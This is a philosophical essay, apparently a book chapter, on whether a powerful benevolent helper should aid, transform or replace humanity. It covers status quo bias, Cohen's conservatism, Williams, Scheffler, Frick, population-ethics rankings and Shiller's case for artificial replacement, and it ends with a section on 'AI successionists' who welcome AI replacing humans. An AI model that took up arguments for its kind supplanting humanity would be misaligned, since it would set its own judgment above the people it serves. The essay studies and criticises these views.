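Suppose everyone who accepted the helper's offer to transform them benefited, and kept enough of their old loves and memories to still be the same person. After a few generations, there might still be nobody alive who much resembled a present-day human. Many people feel this would be a loss, although they could not name anyone who had suffered it. Others suspect this feeling is only a preference for the familiar.

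Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, share this suspicion. They define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. One of their examples is a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% wanted the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% wanted the better one. Some of this may be sensible, since a household used to power cuts may already own a generator. But psychologists have found the same pattern in many other choices, and Bostrom and Ord think it probably affects opinions about human enhancement too.

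### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe, affordable treatment that makes people more intelligent. Some critics expect the long-term results to be bad on balance, because cleverer people might get bored more quickly, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether it would be good to make everyone slightly *less* intelligent instead, and expect most to say no. Critics who say no must believe that human intelligence is at a local optimum, meaning a level from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. Few possible levels are like that, so it would be a surprising coincidence if humans were at one. Anyone who thinks humans are at a local optimum should explain why, and without a good explanation there is reason to suspect bias.

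There is sometimes a good reason to keep a human trait as it is. Evolution has probably given people hearts of about the right size for their bodies. Making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit. Bostrom and Ord don't think either kind of reason justifies keeping intelligence as it is. Evolution favours traits that help people leave descendants, whether or not those traits make their lives go well, and it worked under limits such as scarce food that matter less today. Schools would have to rewrite their courses for cleverer children, but only once, and the benefit would last. Changing people is risky, but the unforeseen effects could be good. A tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen poetry or jokes.

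The President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the test to its own view. It worried that longer lives might be worth less, then asked whether people should undo some of the past century's gains in lifespan. It said it would not want this even if it were possible, but also that it did not consider the present average ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the Council thinks a longer maximum lifespan and a shorter one would both be worse, it should give an argument for that. This seems fair, because "we are used to it" would be an equally good argument for any lifespan people happened to have.

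Bostrom and Ord also have a more elaborate test, in which a chemical nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage, and surely people should take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, their brains will recover while the therapy goes on working, so they will become more intelligent than they were before the accident. To prevent this, they would have to do something like pouring fresh poison into the water, which would be absurd. Bostrom and Ord conclude that if it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, it would also be good to raise it to the same level in a world without the accident.

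This "double reversal test" separates two possible meanings of "the status quo", the present level of intelligence and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. It also addresses worries about drawbacks and risks, because someone who refuses to poison the water has already taken them into account.

Both tests concern only whether the results are good, so a treatment could pass them and still be wrong to impose on people who refused it. The tests also need something that can go up or down, such as intelligence or lifespan. If the helper replaced humour with a pleasure no human has ever felt, it is hard to say what the opposite change would be. In a note, Bostrom and Ord concede that the simple test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, since a wide range of levels is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. So a person can welcome a small increase in intelligence and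 refuse an enormous one without being biased.

In another note, Bostrom and Ord suggest how their argument could extend to large changes. They imagine repeated poisonings, each followed by a therapy and a recovery, until people are far more intelligent than they are now, and ask at which point anyone should have refused the therapy or kept the poison. But twenty acceptable steps can lead somewhere the first generation would not have accepted, as the disappearance of mourning showed. The poisoning series is more persuasive than the mourning one mainly because it is easier to say what a world without grief would lack than what a world of very clever people would lack.

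The simple test is a problem for anyone who would reject every part of the Super Happy People's offer. Hardly anybody thinks humans should feel more pain than they do, so someone who also opposes feeling less must explain why the present amount is right. Pain warns people of injuries, which is a reason to keep some of it, but that doesn't justify the present amount, because some pain, such as a migraine, warns of little.

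### Keeping what is good when something better is available

The reversal test assumes that anyone defending the present state of affairs must show that it is better than the alternatives. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) rejects that assumption and defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. A museum that burned a good painting to make room for a slightly better one would have misunderstood what it means to value a painting. On this view, there would be a reason to keep humanity even if it were well short of the best possible species.

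Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing something for more than the amount of value in it. In particular valuing, a person values a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, as an art lover may value one painting and not merely its beauty. In personal valuing, she values it because of its relation to her. For example, Cohen had used the same eraser since he became a lecturer. He would have hated to lose it even if he could easily have bought another, though nobody else had any reason to care about it.

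The distinction affects who has a reason to preserve humanity. If humanity has particular value, a visitor from another star has a reason to preserve it, just as a foreigner has a reason not to knock down a cathedral. But if people love human ways only because those ways are theirs, the visitor doesn't share that attachment. It should still take people's attachment into account because it cares about them, but this reason would weaken if the attachment faded. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the case for conservation on attachment, since people become attached to the valuable things in their lives and breaking the attachment is painful. This explains much of why people want to keep old erasers and houses, but it gives humanity much less protection against a helper that can make people stop minding the loss.

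*Against Conservatism About Value*, a Substack essay, complains that Cohen has simply turned status quo bias into a principle. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that the bias is sometimes rational, but he doesn't defend every preference for the familiar. In 1985 Coca-Cola drinkers rejected a new formula that had beaten the old one in blind tastings. Nebel doubts that Cohen's principle supports them, because a soft drink isn't valuable for its own sake. If a genie could switch all British drivers to the right without confusion or accidents, the mere fact that they now drive on the left wouldn't seem to be a reason to keep doing so either.

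Nebel's better example is Job, whose family and wealth God lets Satan destroy in the Bible. God eventually gives Job ten new children and twice as many animals, but Job still had reason to wish that his first children had lived, however good the new ones were. If other valuable things are at all like this, someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence can reply to Bostrom and Ord that either change might damage something valuable that already exists, such as a way of life. Nebel considers this only a partial defence, because the reasons for greater intelligence may be stronger. He has shown that people who accept Cohen's principle are not being irrational when they favour what exists, but he says he hasn't given a new argument for the principle itself. The bias could still explain why they find it attractive.

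The case of Job is convincing partly because his children were people, whose lives mattered to them. It is less obvious that a species or a culture deserves the same treatment. *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that many of Cohen's cases can also be explained by the value a thing's history can add to it. A replica of an old cathedral is worth less because it lacks the original's history, so nobody needs a special principle to prefer the original. Transformed descendants, unlike a replica, would have inherited human history as present-day Greeks inherited Homer, provided they still knew and cared about it.

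So Cohen's argument protects existing valuable things, including people, cultures and institutions, but not obviously the human genome. It opposes destroying those things to make something better much more clearly than it opposes adding to them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) conclude in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement* that the argument gives no sweeping objection to enhancement and may even support enhancements that preserve valuable human features. Danaher (2016) goes further in *An evaluative conservative case for biomedical enhancement* and suggests that people may need enhancement to maintain the values they have now. In the story of the poisoned water, for example, people took the gene therapy to stay as they were.

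The principle also favours whatever exists at the time. Once the helper had transformed everyone, the principle would give the transformed people a reason not to change back. It would have given *Australopithecus* a reason to stay as it was, too. Its way of life may have had some value, and its disappearance may have been a real loss, but few people would say it should have continued if that meant humans would never exist.

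### Which side are you on?

Cohen's principle applies to coral reefs as well as to humanity, but the British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people have a reason to stand up for humanity because it is their own species. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he answers critics such as Peter Singer, who regard favouring humans simply because they are human as "speciesism", a prejudice like racism. Williams replies that humans matter more to *us*, and that people can favour them without believing that they matter more to the universe. He thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could matter. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we try to rescue them without asking how rational or self-aware they are.

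Williams also attacks the impartial observer, an ideal that some utilitarians use to correct such favouritism. This observer takes in all the suffering in the world equally, and Williams thinks that anyone who really did so, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. That is alarming if the helper is perfectly compassionate. An observer that also took in everyone's happiness would presumably be less destructive, but would still have no special reason to keep humans rather than some happier species.

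Williams then imagines benevolent and reasonable aliens who have had more success than humans in running peaceful societies. They have found that too much pride in one's species or culture is dangerous, so they will painlessly rid people of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Williams expects humans to split into collaborators, probably including the utilitarians, and resisters, who would appeal to loyalty to their species with slogans such as "Defend humanity". He thinks people already have this ethical idea but seldom need to state it, because no other animal on Earth can make the same appeal for its own kind.

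At the end of the essay, the aliens are fair and far-sighted. They know human history thoroughly, and they judge that human prejudice is incurable and that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. Williams has one question for people who would support humanity's removal on principle: "Which side are you on?" Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) borrows the question for a story about malevolent aliens who attack the Earth. Hardly anyone would hesitate to answer it in that case, but it is much harder to answer when the aliens are kind and might be right.

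Singer replied in 2009 that people ask "Which side are you on?" in wars and political witch-hunts to stop anyone from considering what is right. He would answer that he was on the side that did what was right. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could see no alternative to removing humanity. But if there really were no alternative, he thought people should resist the instinct to side with their own species.

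The Australian philosopher Julian Savulescu, who favours enhancement, attacked the essay at greater length in the same year. *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams, lists among Savulescu's complaints that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and sexism. Williams had argued that racists, when challenged, had to invent further reasons, such as the supposed stupidity of their victims, whereas "it's a human being" works as a reason by itself. He admitted that a critic could take this as a sign of how deep the prejudice in favour of humans goes.

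Savulescu also objects that species membership is arbitrary, since nobody earns it. But nobody earns their parents either, and most people think they may do more for their own mother than for a stranger's. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) examines a similar argument, that people may resist radical departures from human nature because it is theirs, whether or not it has value in itself. The comparison with families seems the best way to understand Williams, and it limits what he can defend. A father may spend his money on his own daughter when other children need it more, but he may not help her cover up a murder. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could justify refusing to die out for the sake of a happier species, but it would not justify keeping slaves because slavery is an old human custom.

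A third complaint is that Williams relies on a disputed theory of reasons. He thought that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with motives she already has. If so, neither the helper nor a person who feels no loyalty to humanity has a reason of this kind to join the resisters. The helper can recognise and respect this loyalty in people, but can't share it.

It is not entirely clear what loyalty to humanity protects. Williams's aliens change only human attitudes and customs, not biology, yet the resisters still think they are defending humanity, so they must care about more than the biological species. People also stay loyal to relatives who change. A grandmother does not usually disown a grandson who emigrates and raises his children in another language, and she would have no more reason to disown one whose memory was better than hers. But families sometimes lose touch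 completely. If the helper's pupils were like the last children in *Childhood's End*, who no longer cared about their parents, loyalty would give those parents little reason to be pleased that their line had continued.

### If nobody came after us

Loyalty to a group is loyalty to its past and present members. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that people also depend, far more than they realise, on those who will live after them. In his doomsday case, a man learns that he will live to a normal old age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after his death. Scheffler thinks most people would be horrified and would lose interest in much of what they were doing. Looking for a cure for cancer that was decades away would seem pointless, and perhaps so would writing a novel or a work of history.

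Part of the horror might come from knowing that one's children would die young. To rule this out, Scheffler borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which humans have become infertile and nobody has had a baby for twenty-five years. Everyone now alive can live out a full life, but Scheffler, like James, expects the same loss of heart. He concludes that people's confidence in their own activities depends more on the existence of future strangers than on their own survival, since people know they will die and mostly carry on regardless.

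Scheffler's claim is a conjecture about psychology, supported by imagined cases rather than experiments. Some of his commentators are more hopeful. Susan Wolf suggests that people in an infertile world might recover and find enough meaning in caring for one another and in music or conversation. Harry Frankfurt notes that many things people enjoy don't depend on anyone coming later. That may well be true of dinner with friends, but less so of cancer research. Scheffler's argument also seems to make the value of the future depend on the morale of people alive now. If that were its only value, the helper could prevent the damage by hiding the coming extinction, but most people who care about the future would not think this solved the problem.

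A transformed humanity would be very different from an empty Earth, but whether it would satisfy people depends on what they want from the future. Someone who spends her life on cancer research wants cancer to stop killing people, so she would have no complaint if her descendants couldn't get it. A poet who writes in Welsh, however, needs readers who know Welsh. Seana Shiffrin, in a commentary published with Scheffler's lectures, asks whether people want the particular things they value to survive, or want there to still be people who value things for good reasons. If they want the second, then descendants with strange tastes might be enough, even if they had forgotten all of today's poems.

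The adults at the end of *Childhood's End* are in something like the infertile world, and the magnificent beings who come after them do not comfort them. Although this is only a novel, their despair seems believable, and it suggests that successors reassure people only if they carry on something those people cared about. Biological descent isn't enough, since the last children were the adults' own, and it may not be necessary either. A childless teacher can leave her work to her pupils, and if the helper's own young seriously took up human music and medicine, some people would be consoled.

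### A reason to sustain humanity without multiplying it

Scheffler starts from what the future means to people now. Johann Frick argues more directly in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He points to human capacities for language, reasoning, morality, art and science. Many people think a species such as the tiger has final value too, and that its extinction would be a loss beyond the harm to individual tigers.

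It might seem to follow that there should be as many humans or tigers as possible. Frick denies this. He thinks that the right response to something valuable depends on what kind of thing it is, and often isn't to produce more of it. A person who values friendship has reason to be a good friend to the friends she has. She has misunderstood friendship if she tries to collect as many friends as she can. Likewise, someone who values tigers wants the species to survive and flourish, but doesn't think that twenty million tigers would be a thousand times better than twenty thousand. So people have a reason to make sure that humanity continues, and this gives them no reason to increase its numbers. (The total view, which does favour adding happy people, reaches the survival of humanity by another route.)

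If humanity is valuable because it can reason and make art, then descendants who reason better and make greater art have everything that made it valuable. Intelligent beings with no human ancestors might have it too, in which case it is hard to see why the helper shouldn't let humans die out and replace them with more gifted beings. Frick can answer, as Cohen would, that a reason to sustain a valuable thing is a reason to sustain that particular thing, just as a reason to preserve tigers is not satisfied by breeding a more impressive cat.

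That answer requires some account of when humanity has survived a change. Having descendants isn't enough, since humans descend from *Australopithecus*, which is extinct. Suppose that in one future, people with unaltered human bodies grow up in the helper's nurseries, speak its language and know nothing of human history. In another, engineered descendants could no longer have children with present-day humans, but they still bury their dead, argue about justice and laugh at *Don Quixote*. Biologists would call only the first group *Homo sapiens*. Yet if the aim is to keep what Frick values in humanity as a continuing tradition, the second group seems to be the better heir, because the first has the human capacities but would have to start the tradition again from nothing.

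Frick's view also makes conservation much less demanding. If the reason is to sustain humanity rather than to have as many humans as possible, not everyone has to remain as they are. A few million people who chose to live and die as humans do now could keep humanity going while their neighbours became something else. One person's transformation would not endanger humanity, just as one person's emigration does not endanger a country. Humanity would be at risk if almost everyone chose to transform, and it would be a separate problem if the remaining community kept its children ignorant of the alternatives so that they would stay.

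### Keeping humanity and keeping people

Having a reason to preserve humanity does not give anyone a right to forbid changes to it. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen warning readers not to expect him to say how much weight his conservative reason has against others, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes the bias he defends as non-absolute. That bias could settle a choice in favour of the present human character over a slightly better one, but nothing about it suggests that it could outweigh the deaths of thousands of children a day.

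Conservation would also be a strange aim if it included everything that exists. Nebel points out that keeping things as they are sometimes preserves injustice and harm, and Cohen, who remained a socialist, did not want to conserve injustice. The helper could eliminate malaria without going against Cohen's view, because malaria was never one of the valuable things. Cruelty is a slightly harder case, because people have always been cruel and a humanity without cruelty would be less like the present one, but that isn't a reason to regret the change.

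The hard cases are those where something good seems to depend on something bad. Perhaps nobody can love one person above all others without being open to jealousy and grief. If so, a helper that removed the grief might damage the love, and Cohen's reason would then count against removing it. But the dependence has to be shown in each case. Job's new children, for example, did not make the loss of his first ones part of a valuable pattern, and people tend to see such connections in whatever they have had to endure.

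His story also creates a problem for anyone who would use Cohen's principle to keep the helper away. Humanity now survives by replacing people who die with people who are born. If another daughter can't make up for the death of Job's daughter, then births don't make up for those deaths either, and the most obvious way to conserve people, as existing things of value, is to stop them from dying. So the principle gives the helper a reason to cure ageing, even though the cure might change human life more than any other kind of aid. People who had lived for six hundred years might have little patience for novels about growing old, but some of them would be the only native speakers of languages that would otherwise have died with them, and could still explain what the words meant.

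## How does population ethics rank the options?

A cure for ageing would change how many people ever live, and substitution would change who they are. A helper choosing between these outcomes has to compare worlds with different people in different numbers. Philosophers call a theory of these comparisons a population axiology. In *Population axiology*, Greaves surveys the main proposals and finds serious objections to all of them.

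Each proposal starts with a number for how well a person's whole life goes. A life at zero is on the borderline of being worth living, and a life below zero is bad for the person who has it. For *n* people whose lives are at levels *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, four of the proposals are:

- **Total view:** value = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ
- **Average view:** value = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) ÷ *n*
- **Critical-level view:** value = (*w*₁ − *c*) + (*w*₂ − *c*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *c*), where *c* is a fixed level above zero
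- **Narrow person-affecting view:** value = the sum of *w* for those people who are alive at the time of the choice

On the critical-level view, an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above the critical level *c*. The narrow person-affecting view builds on the philosopher Jan Narveson's remark that we are in favour of making people happy "but neutral about making happy people". Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, call this version presentist. All four proposals rank outcomes as better or worse, but none settles what a helper may do to people to bring about the better one.

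### One example, four rankings

Suppose 8 billion people are alive when the helper arrives, and it can foresee how well everyone after them will live. The numbers are invented and populations are in billions, so a total of 900 means 900 billion units of welfare.

| Option | Alive now | Later | Total | Average | Critical level of 10 | Alive now only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Leaving alone | 8 at 50 | 10 at 50 | 900 | 50 | 720 | 400 |
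| B. Aid | 8 at 65 | 10 at 70 | 1,220 | 67.8 | 1,040 | 520 |
| C. Survivable transformation | 8 at 90 | 10 at 90 | 1,620 | 90 | 1,440 | 720 |
| D. Fatal transformation | 8 at 20 | 18 at 90 | 1,780 | 68.5 | 1,520 | 160 |
| E. Substitution | 8 at 40 | 40 at 90 | 3,920 | 81.7 | 3,440 | 320 |
| F. Crowded substitution | 8 at 40 | 400 at 4 | 1,920 | 4.7 | −2,160 | 320 |

In a fatal transformation, the change is so great that nobody survives it. Each person's life ends early, at a level of 20, and a new being at a level of 90 takes over the body. The later population therefore includes 8 billion replacements as well as the 10 billion who come afterwards. In substitution, present people live out their lives, less happily because no grandchildren will follow them, and 40 billion other beings inherit the planet. These beings need less food and space, so there are four times as many of them as there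 would have been humans. In crowded substitution, 400 billion beings have lives barely worth living.

All four views rank survivable transformation above aid, and aid above leaving humanity alone. The three options contain the same number of people, and everyone is better off with aid than without it and better off still with transformation, so any sensible theory that considers only welfare will give this order. Cohen could still object, because the table leaves out his reasons for keeping valuable things as they are. But population ethics supports keeping the helper away only if the help makes lives worse.

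The views rank the other options differently. The total view ranks substitution first and crowded substitution a distant second. The critical-level view also ranks substitution first but puts crowded substitution last, because each life at 4 counts as minus 6. The average view ranks survivable transformation first, because the 8 billion people at 40 pull the average for substitution down to 81.7. The narrow person-affecting view also ranks survivable transformation first, because people now alive do best under it. It gives both kinds of substitution the same score, below leaving humanity alone, even though the later beings fare very differently.

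### Whether people survive the change

A single procedure could count as survivable or fatal depending on which theory of personal identity is right. On the narrow person-affecting view, the score falls from 720, the best in the column, to 160, the worst, if the beings who wake up are not the people who went to sleep.

Suppose the helper thinks there is a chance *s* that people survive. The expected score is then 160 + 560*s*. This is more than the 520 for aid only if *s* is above about 64%, and more than the 400 for leaving people alone only if *s* is above about 43%. (If what matters is connectedness, which comes in degrees, a fraction could take the place of the probability.)

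On the total view, the score rises slightly if people don't survive, from 1,620 to 1,780. It rises because each new being is assumed to get a full 90 units of welfare after the person it replaced has had 20. If instead each body's whole history contains 90 units, and a new being replaces the person after the first 20, the new being gets 70 and the total is 160 + 560 + 900, which is again 1,620. The total view adds up welfare regardless of whether it belongs to one person or two. A woman who learned that the procedure would kill her might reasonably think the total view leaves out the most important thing about it.

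The critical-level view is slightly more sensitive. In the same revised case, its score falls from 1,440 to 1,360 because it subtracts 10 for each of the 8 billion additional people.

### The average depends on strangers

The average view ranks transformed humans above their replacements only because the table excludes people who have already died. If 100 billion people have already lived, at an average welfare level of 10, then the average for all of history is 22.2 under survivable transformation and 33.2 under substitution, so the average view ranks substitution higher.

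*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves a general result of this kind. If a large enough background population is unaffected by the choice, the average view and many others rank options the same way as some theory that adds up a separate value for each life. For the average view, that theory is the critical-level view with *c* set at the average welfare of the background population.

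The background might also include the helper's own species. If an enormous number of aliens live at 200, even transformed humans at 90 lower the average, so having fewer of them is better. Survivable transformation would again rank first, but leaving humanity alone would now rank above substitution. It is hard to believe that whether humans should give way to other beings depends on how happy aliens are in another galaxy.

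### Enormous numbers of poor lives

On the total view, crowded substitution scores 1,920 and survivable transformation 1,620, so crowded substitution is better, although almost everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Derek Parfit called the general version of this result the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view implies that for any world, however good, some larger world is better even though no life in it is more than barely worth living. With 900 billion later beings at 4, crowded substitution would have the same total as ordinary substitution.

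On the total view, a helper choosing from this table would not pick crowded substitution, because ordinary substitution scores twice as high. But suppose a being at 4 used only a hundredth of the energy of a being at 90. The same energy would then produce more than four times as much welfare if it supported beings at 4, and on the total view, the helper should fill the planet with them.

In the table, a very low critical level is enough to avoid this verdict, since crowded substitution falls below survivable transformation once *c* reaches about 0.8. Ordinary substitution doesn't fall below survivable transformation until *c* reaches about 77, and at that level the lives of people today, at 50, would make the world worse.

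Even a critical level of 10 can favour adding miserable lives over mildly good ones. Suppose 8 billion people are living at 40, and the only choice is between adding a billion people at −20 and adding 400 billion people at 4. The miserable lives subtract 30 from the score and the mildly good ones subtract 2,400, so the critical-level view favours adding the miserable lives. The average view gives the same ranking, since the average would fall to 33.3 with the miserable lives and to 4.7 with the mildly good ones. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. Greaves explains that a low critical level gives results close to the Repugnant Conclusion, while a high one makes the Sadistic Conclusion worse.

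Some philosophers replace the critical level with a range. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* describes views on which adding a life within the range produces a population that is not comparable with the original. With a range from 0 to 10, the helper could not rank crowded substitution against survivable transformation, so it would avoid the conclusion that the crowded world is better but could no longer conclude that it is worse.

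### People who owe their lives to the choice

The table lists 10 billion later people under both leaving alone and aid, but they would be almost entirely different people. Each child comes from a particular egg and sperm, so a couple who conceives a month later has a different child. If the helper cures malaria, people who would have died of it live to have children, and others move, marry and conceive at different times. After a century or two, hardly anyone alive would have existed if the helper had stayed away.

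This creates what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose the helper leaves humanity alone, and a woman born two hundred years later learns that the helper could have ended disease long before her time. She may wish that history had gone better, but she can't complain that the decision made her worse off, because she would never have existed if the helper had acted. Likewise, if the helper transformed people, their descendants might dislike what it had done, but they could not say it had harmed them, provided their lives were worth living.

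It is therefore hard for a person-affecting view to give any weight to the distant future. It could count everyone who will exist whatever the helper does, but after a few generations there are no such people. The narrow view leaves later people out, with results that hardly anyone accepts. For example, wasteful aid that raises present people to 66 by ruining the soil and leaves the next 10 billion at 1 would score 528, more than the 520 for ordinary aid.

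The narrow view is also an unreliable defence of humanity. In *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, EJT (2024) points out that if such views are true, creating many happy people doesn't count as a benefit of preventing extinction, so some people are probably spending too much on preventing it. In the table, the narrow view ranks substitution below leaving humanity alone only because present people get 40 instead of 50. If the helper could bring the last humans to 51 by entertaining them, the ranking would reverse.

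Most people also believe that if a child would be in agony until she died, that is a strong reason not to conceive her, though the happiness of a different child may be no reason to conceive him. Together, these beliefs are called the procreation asymmetry. The narrow view doesn't capture the belief about agony, because substitution would still score 320 even if the 40 billion successors were going to live at −90.

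One repair is to count later lives only when they fall below zero. No later life in the table does, but a real future would contain some terrible ones. Suppose one in fifty of the 10 billion later people in an undisturbed humanity lived at −50. They would subtract 10 from the score, and the others would add nothing. The best outcome would then be for humanity to die out with the present generation, unless childlessness made people unhappy enough to outweigh the 10. Accommodating the asymmetry this way gives more weight to possible victims than the narrow view does, but no more support for humanity's survival.

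### Why no theory gets everything right

Philosophers have proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy all of several conditions that seem obviously right, so even a helper far more intelligent than humans could not find one that does.

A simple version of the argument starts from survivable transformation, with 18 billion people at 90. Suppose we add 400 billion people at 1, in a place where they affect nobody. The original people are as well off as before, and the newcomers have lives worth living, so the world does not seem to have become worse. Now suppose we share the welfare equally and increase it slightly, so that all 418 billion people are at 5. The total rises from 2,020 to 2,090 and the inequality disappears, which looks like an improvement. It follows that 418 billion people at 5 are better than 18 billion at 90.

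Someone who rejects this conclusion must find a fault in the steps. The average and critical-level views imply that adding the newcomers made things worse. Greaves describes Geometrism, a theory that allows the addition but gives most weight to the best-off people, so it can reject the sharing. It has the ugly result that taking 40 units from someone at 100 and giving them to someone at 20 makes the world worse, even though both end up at 60. Theodore Sider devised the theory but didn't propose it as true. Others deny that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second better than a third, the first must be better than the third. Under the total view, every step holds, and so does the conclusion.

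The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved impossibility results from weaker assumptions, so finding a flaw in one version would not remove the problem. A more intelligent helper could not remove the contradiction either. Even if moral realism is true and the helper knows which of the attractive assumptions is false, people could not test its theory by checking that it gives acceptable answers in every case, because no theory does. They could still rely on comparisons on which most theories agree, such as the one between aiding humanity and leaving it alone.

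### The case for replacing humanity

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues for substitution. Shiller assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds with every morally relevant trait they choose, including consciousness, and without human defects such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nothing could satisfy. He thinks people should then engineer humanity's extinction and devote the Earth's resources to beings with better lives.

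Shiller thinks each generation could be much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He does not want anyone to use force or commit suicide, and he would not stop people from having children. He leaves open whether replacing humanity is a duty or merely "the good and decent thing" to do.

His main premise is that people should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from them, even if it changes who those generations are. He defends this by starting from the belief, shared by almost everyone, that it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain today. The people who lived in the ruined world would owe their existence to that decision, so our reasons to avoid it must concern how well off future people will be, whoever they are, rather than whether particular people are made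 worse off.

Shiller then asks why it would be acceptable to turn down a much better future to avoid a small loss. If the choice determines who will exist, it doesn't raise or lower any particular person's welfare, so it is hard to distinguish harming the future from failing to benefit it. He adds that most important policies have some bad effects on later people. If those effects counted and the good ones didn't, we would have to reject policies that were beneficial overall.

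This is a good argument against ignoring the future, but it leaves open whether the number of future beings matters. Someone could believe that whoever comes next should have the best possible life without thinking that there should be more of them. That belief is a reason to prefer substitution to leaving humanity alone, because later beings would have much better lives, but not to prefer it to survivable transformation, in which later people are also at 90.

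Shiller considers the objection that humans could improve themselves instead. He replies that it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that weren't designed for repair, and that humans would still need a lot of food and space. That is reasonable if the engineers are human, but a helper that can safely transform people has already solved the repair problem and could presumably reduce how much food and space they need. If transformed humans could have 40 billion descendants at 90, their scores on the four views would be 4,320, 90, 3,840 and 720, all higher than substitution's. Substitution does so well in the table mainly because of the assumption that humans, however transformed, take up more room.

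Other critics might say that hardship and imperfection make human lives deeper. Shiller answers that designers could include as much imperfection as was good for the new beings. Like Bostrom and Ord, he doubts that humans happen to have the right amount already. Others might value humans for adding to the world's diversity, but he replies that artificial beings could be far more varied. He adds that keeping a token number of humans in small communities would fit the spirit of his proposal.

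That concession matters more than it may seem, because even the total view gives very little reason to prefer a world where humans are extinct to one where they are outnumbered. Suppose 10 million humans living at 90 used resources that could have supported 40 million successors at the same level. Keeping those humans would reduce the total of 3,920 by 2.7, which is less than a tenth of one per cent. Frick's reason to sustain humanity without multiplying it might easily outweigh so small a loss.

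It is also doubtful that extinction would harm present people as little as Shiller's premise requires, if Scheffler is right that they would despair if no one were going to come after them. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that such offspring could make people's lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after theirs. If he is right, the last humans might not despair. But his argument is at least as good a reason to have artificial offspring alongside human ones as to have them instead.

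Shiller allows that readers may treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could hold that humans have irreplaceable value, that we owe future generations very little, that artificial minds are impossible, or that we could never know we had made one. Doubts about consciousness affect the total view most. Successors without experiences would have no welfare, so substitution would score 320, the lowest total in the table. If the probability that they are conscious is *q*, the expected total is 320 + 3,600*q*, which exceeds the total for survivable transformation only if *q* is above about 36%.

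### People who would welcome a successor

Some people in the technology industry already hope for something like substitution. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, calls them AI successionists. In September 2025 Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Some attendees worked for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

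The organiser, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a torch that humanity carries, and asked whether AI might carry it further. This is close to the total view, which values welfare wherever it occurs. But a torch can light another and go on burning, so the comparison is a better argument for creating new minds than for losing the old ones. A researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because the machines had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. That would console only someone who thought the machines cared about what the writers had cared about, and training on a text doesn't guarantee this.

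Other successionists seem to value intelligence more than welfare. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement, describes it as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Under all four views, intelligence has value only if it makes somebody's life better. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* warns that anyone whose formula gives the highest value to a uniform cloud of gas should distrust the formula. The commenter adds that a successionist need not maximise anything, and might simply come to admire an AI for its compassion and intelligence.

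Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. Like Williams's argument, this is a good answer to anyone who claims that the universe prefers AI. But successors would also be valuable to themselves once they existed, so her reply needs the further claim that people may give some priority to their own lives and communities over lives that have not begun. This claim is plausible, and less extreme than the narrow person-affecting view, which gives those future lives no weight.

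*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for successionism's appeal. People who build AI while fearing what it will do are under strain, and it is comforting to believe that the future will be good and that they are its heroes. This may explain why successionism spreads, but it doesn't show that successionism is false, and humans also find it comforting to believe that the universe would be much poorer without them.

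Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides how many people reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to take over from our species. These people hope for survivable transformation, in which they become posthumans themselves, perhaps by uploading their minds to computers. If uploading only makes a copy and the original person dies, they would get fatal transformation instead, but that would hardly matter on the total view.

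### Choosing without knowing which theory is right

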